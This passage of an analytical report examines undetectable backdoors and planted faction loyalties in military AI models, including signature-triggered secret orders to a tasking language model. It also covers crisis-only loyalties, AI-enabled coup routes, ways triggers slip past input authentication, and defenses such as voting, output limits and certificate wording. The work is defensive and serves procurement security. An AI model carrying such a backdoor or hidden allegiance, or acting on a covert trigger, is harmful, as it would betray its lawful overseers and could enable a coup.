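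Signed commands fit the language model much more closely. Its inputs are digital text, which arrives exactly as the sender wrote it, and many people have legitimate reasons to write to it. If the model contained a signature checker and a switch, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, a message with a valid signature would act as a secret order. The signature also identifies the beneficiary, because only the key-holder can sign, whereas anyone who learned of a secret phrase could use it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved for classifiers that collecting triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones, and a signature checker in front of a language model would give the plotters similar protection against impostors.

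However, the signature identifies a key, not a person. If the police arrest the general leading the plot and an aide takes the key, the model will obey the aide. It will not favor the general's cause unless the plotters have separately trained it to do so.

Plotters can also get sustained behaviour more easily from a language model. With the obfuscated backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues, they can train the hidden second model to do whatever they like, but the effect lasts only while the secret is in the text that the model reads. If a tasking system started each order with a fresh prompt, the plotters would have to send a trigger every time, and each trigger would leave a record.

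The cryptographic results closely fit the military case in what the backdoor does, but not in how well it is hidden. The certifier has the weights and may be able to find the signature checker in them, because nobody can yet obfuscate a program of this size.

### Loyalty without a trigger

A contractor could also train the language model to favour a faction all the time. The model might give a certain commander's units the safer tasks, or follow that commander when a superior has ordered something else. This needs no key or secret input, so the undetectability proofs don't apply. Such a loyalty may still be hard to find, but it affects the model's answers to ordinary orders, which a certifier can measure.

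For example, the certifier could write orders for a dangerous task that two units are equally suited to carry out, and swap their commanders' names at random. An impartial model would give each commander's unit the task half the time. If the model favoured one commander and chose that commander's unit only 45% of the time, 400 trials would typically put the result two standard deviations below one half. At 49%, the certifier would need 10,000 trials.

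The certifier also has to guess whom the model might favour. Fifty senior officers form 1,225 pairs, so running 400 trials on each pair would take 490,000 trials. Chance alone would put about 56 pairs beyond two standard deviations, and the certifier would have to retest those. A computer can run this many trials without using real vehicles.

A loyalty that appears only in a crisis is harder to test. The contractor might train the model to follow the general staff's orders when they conflict with the president's. The crisis would then change the model's behaviour without anyone sending a trigger. A certifier can stage such a conflict on the test range, but a capable model might distinguish it from a real crisis.

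Forethought also lists the danger of an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. A head of state could order the creation of such a workforce. Its models would pass any test of obedience to the chain of command, since the person misusing them would be at the top of that chain. A technical certificate can't prevent this kind of misuse, which is a matter for law and politics.

### Checking where inputs come from

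Since every trigger must arrive as an input, an armed force can defend itself by controlling the model's inputs. Cameras and headquarters can sign everything they send with keys that the armed force holds, and a separate program can reject anything without a valid signature. The signature backdoor also uses digital signatures to recognize its trigger.

Authentication blocks inputs from outsiders who break into a radio link or slip a file onto a server. It is much weaker against people who are allowed to use the system, and Forethought names military officials among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. An officer authorized to issue orders can hide a trigger in a properly signed order. A genuine camera will sign an unaltered picture of a truck that plotters have painted with a trigger pattern. A signed intelligence report may quote an intercepted message in which an enemy has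 hidden a trigger.

The armed force can make hidden triggers harder to send by restricting what the input can contain. Suppose an order is a form with ten fields, each with 16 permitted values. The form then holds 40 bits, too few for the 512-bit Ed25519 signatures mentioned earlier or the 128-bit seed in the obfuscated backdoor. A 40-bit password would still fit, but there are only about 1.1 trillion possible forms. A certifier with enough computers to test 100,000 forms a second could test them all in about four months, and would find the backdoor if the disloyal answer were recognisable.

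This protection disappears if the model also reads earlier orders, because several forms together can hold a longer secret. The forms would also stop commanders from explaining what they want in their own words, and letting them do that is the main reason to use a language model for this job.

An easier defense for images is for the drone to discard the least significant bits of every picture before the classifier receives it, which would destroy a signature hidden there. An attacker who expected this could hide the signature in more significant bits with an error-correcting code, but this would change the picture more.

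A conventional program can also check the language model's output. If a signed order authorises reconnaissance in one sector until 18:00, the program can block any task that involves opening fire, another sector or a later time. The plotters' secret order would then have no effect outside the limits a lawful commander had set. Within those limits, the model could still send every drone to watch an empty road while the plotters used a different one.

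### Requiring several models to agree

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. If the providers really are independent, a backdoor key for one model doesn't work on the others.

Suppose three contractors each build a target classifier, and each classifier has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor that the plotters control. The protection depends on the voting rule:

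| Rule for attacking | Chance that plotters can cause a wrongful attack | Chance that plotters can prevent an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three must say "hostile" | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three must say "hostile" | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring all the classifiers to agree before an attack gives loyal troops the best protection, but it also makes it easier for plotters to shield their own vehicles, because a single compromised classifier can block any attack. An armed force that feared both would do better to require a majority.

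Models without backdoors also disagree. If three classifiers are each right 97% of the time and their mistakes are independent, at least one will differ from the others on about 8.7% of images. An armed force that processes 10,000 images a day would have about 870 disagreements to resolve. Real classifiers trained on similar images would probably share many mistakes and disagree less often, but the shared mistakes would also show that the models are not fully independent.

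One backdoor could reach all three classifiers if the three contractors adapted the same public model, bought pictures from the same supplier or used the same software library. The certifier can look for shared origins in the training records, although a dishonest contractor might leave them out. The program that counts the votes also needs protection, since whoever controls it can change the result without controlling any of the models.

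Voting works less well for the language model, because even two models without backdoors will often divide the same order into different tasks. A second contractor's model could instead check something narrower, such as whether each proposed task follows from the signed order. A person would review any task that fails the check.

### What a certificate could state

The table lists statements that a certificate for the two models might contain:

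| Statement | What supports it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor exists | No available method | Any backdoor that inspection misses, including one that consists only in somebody's knowing a key |
| No known tool found a backdoor | Scan results, with the version and error rates of each tool | Cryptographic backdoors, or a contractor who changed the model until it passed the same tools |
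| The model met its standard on the test range | Test records and a description of the conditions | Any trigger or situation that the tests did not include |
| The contractor trained the model as specified, with honest randomness | A seed that the contractor could not choose, and a check of the whole run | Poisoned data, a specification that already contains the backdoor, or a flaw in the checking system |
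| The system accepts inputs only from authenticated sources | Signed inputs, a tested filter, and control of the signing keys | Authorised insiders, stolen keys, or triggers in a filmed scene or quoted text |
| Several independently built models must agree before the system acts | Separate contractors, data and starting models, and a tested voting program | Shared suppliers, or plotters at more than one contractor |
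| The model in service is the file that the certifier examined | A comparison of hashes each time the system loads the model | A backdoor that was already in the file |

A certifier cannot honestly sign the statement a minister would most like to read, "no backdoor exists". A certifier can sign the other statements if the evidence supports them, but the wording needs care. Readers could mistake "no known tool found a backdoor" for "no backdoor exists", so the certificate should list the tools used, their detection rates, and the kinds of attack on which researchers measured those rates.

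Claims based on test results need similar limits. If the classifier makes no dangerous mistake in 10,000 trials, the certifier can state with 95% confidence that its rate of such mistakes is below about 0.03%. That figure applies only to images like those in the trials, so it doesn't cover images containing a backdoor trigger.

A certifier can't attest to how a model was trained from the contractor's training records alone, because they show only what the contractor claims to have done. The certifier also needs a replay of the training, a cryptographic proof or signed hardware records to connect those records to the delivered weights. It is even harder to establish after delivery that the contractor chose its random values honestly, so the armed force has to require this in the contract before training begins.

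The last three statements describe the system around the model or the handling of its file. They are useful because most remain true even if the model has a backdoor that nobody can find. A certifier who can't vouch for the model can still certify that a disloyal output would have to get past an input filter, a limit on tasks and a second contractor's model.

### What US rules require

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). If a weapon can select and attack targets without further human action, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt, including some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Weapons that don't go through the review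 still have to pass tests.

The directive covers sabotage. Its definition of "failure" includes infiltration of the industrial supply chain, and it repeatedly calls for systems that resist interference by unauthorised parties. But the evidence it requires comes mainly from testing the product. Developers must verify the hardware and software, test the system in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and confirm that any AI is robust "according to design requirements". A model with an undetectable backdoor could pass all of these checks.

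The directive comes closest to requiring evidence about training in its "traceable" principle, which calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents. An auditor could use this principle to demand the contractor's records. But the directive doesn't require proof that the delivered weights came from the training those records describe, and it has no rule on where a trainer's random numbers come from.

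It also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a system's algorithms on new data. This makes military sense, but every retraining produces a new file that the earlier scans and training evidence don't cover. After a change, testers must check that critical safety features still work, but a backdoor added during the update could leave all those features working.

The directive probably covers the classifier better than the language model. It excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a language model that writes tasks at headquarters could fall outside it, even though that model is a better place than the classifier to plant an allegiance. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system itself, which would require a new definition.

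That definition may change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether a newer text has replaced it.

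The memorandum comes close to banning planted allegiances by requiring agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Someone with a backdoor key could secretly degrade a system. But a contractor can sign the clause and keep the key, and if the backdoor is undetectable, no efficient inspection will find it. The clause would still help prosecutors if the key turned up later.

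Two other parts of the memorandum could help. It orders standard methods for testing and for "conformity verification", a term it doesn't define, which could include checking that a model matches its training records. It also tells agencies to bring in models from multiple vendors. Its stated reasons are faster access to new models and less dependence on single suppliers, but buying from several vendors can protect against backdoors only if the models are used to check one another.

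Congress has considered further rules in the defence authorisation bills for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and require systems to record how they selected targets. Most of the draft's language follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The House version would create a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development through operation, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

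Records of target selection could preserve a trigger after its first use, which might let investigators recover a key or prove tampering. As these accounts describe them, neither bill would require evidence that a contractor trained a model as specified. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Senate draft would also give a proposed robotics command its own operational test authority. The organisation that wants the drones would then help judge whether they are ready. The administration has asked to cut the budget of the Pentagon's existing test office by two-thirds.

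Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required teams that use AI to write software to record the models, versions and significant data sets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar rule for models inside weapons would make shared origins easier to find, but the accuracy of the record would still depend on the contractor filling it in truthfully.

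Written guidelines don't guarantee that projects will follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials answered that their project's requirements didn't align with the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in service. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but an armed force that can't find backdoors before a system enters service needs to monitor it afterwards.

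### Whether the theorems should govern procurement

One view is that buyers should write every contract as if the contractor could plant an undetectable backdoor. A backdoor has to work only once, so a long record of clean scans and good behaviour gives little assurance, and an insider at the contractor may have years to prepare. Buyers also have to arrange for evidence about training at the start. If they wait for proof that the attack is practical, they will already own models that lack this evidence. Many of the precautions would also stop cruder attacks. For example, a check of the whole training run detects later edits to the weights, even by someone who knows no cryptography.

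The opposing view is that plotters would choose an easier method, such as poisoning the training data, bribing an operator, stealing a lawful signing key or replacing the model during an update. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, highlights a route that Forethought had identified, in which attackers hack many autonomous military systems at once, disabling some and taking control of others. None of this requires a backdoor in a model. An armed force that spent its security budget on cryptographic proofs of training but left its update server exposed would have made itself less safe.

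For the two models in this case, the second view is the better guide to spending. The certifier has plain weights, and no white-box theorem firmly covers either model, whereas plotters can already use poisoned data and stolen keys.

The theorems should still limit what a certificate claims, and they justify some inexpensive contract terms. An armed force can supply the seed, demand plain weights and a published training method, keep hashes of everything, and store the inputs the model receives in service. Hardware attestation slows training only a little and may be worth buying for any model that can direct weapons. Replayable training costs far more and is harder to justify, except for a small model that will stay in service for many years.

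If the contractor offers the language model only as a service on its own servers, the signature backdoor needs no obfuscation, and no efficient testing through prompts will find it. The buyer should make access to the weights a condition of purchase for a model that gives tasks to armed units.
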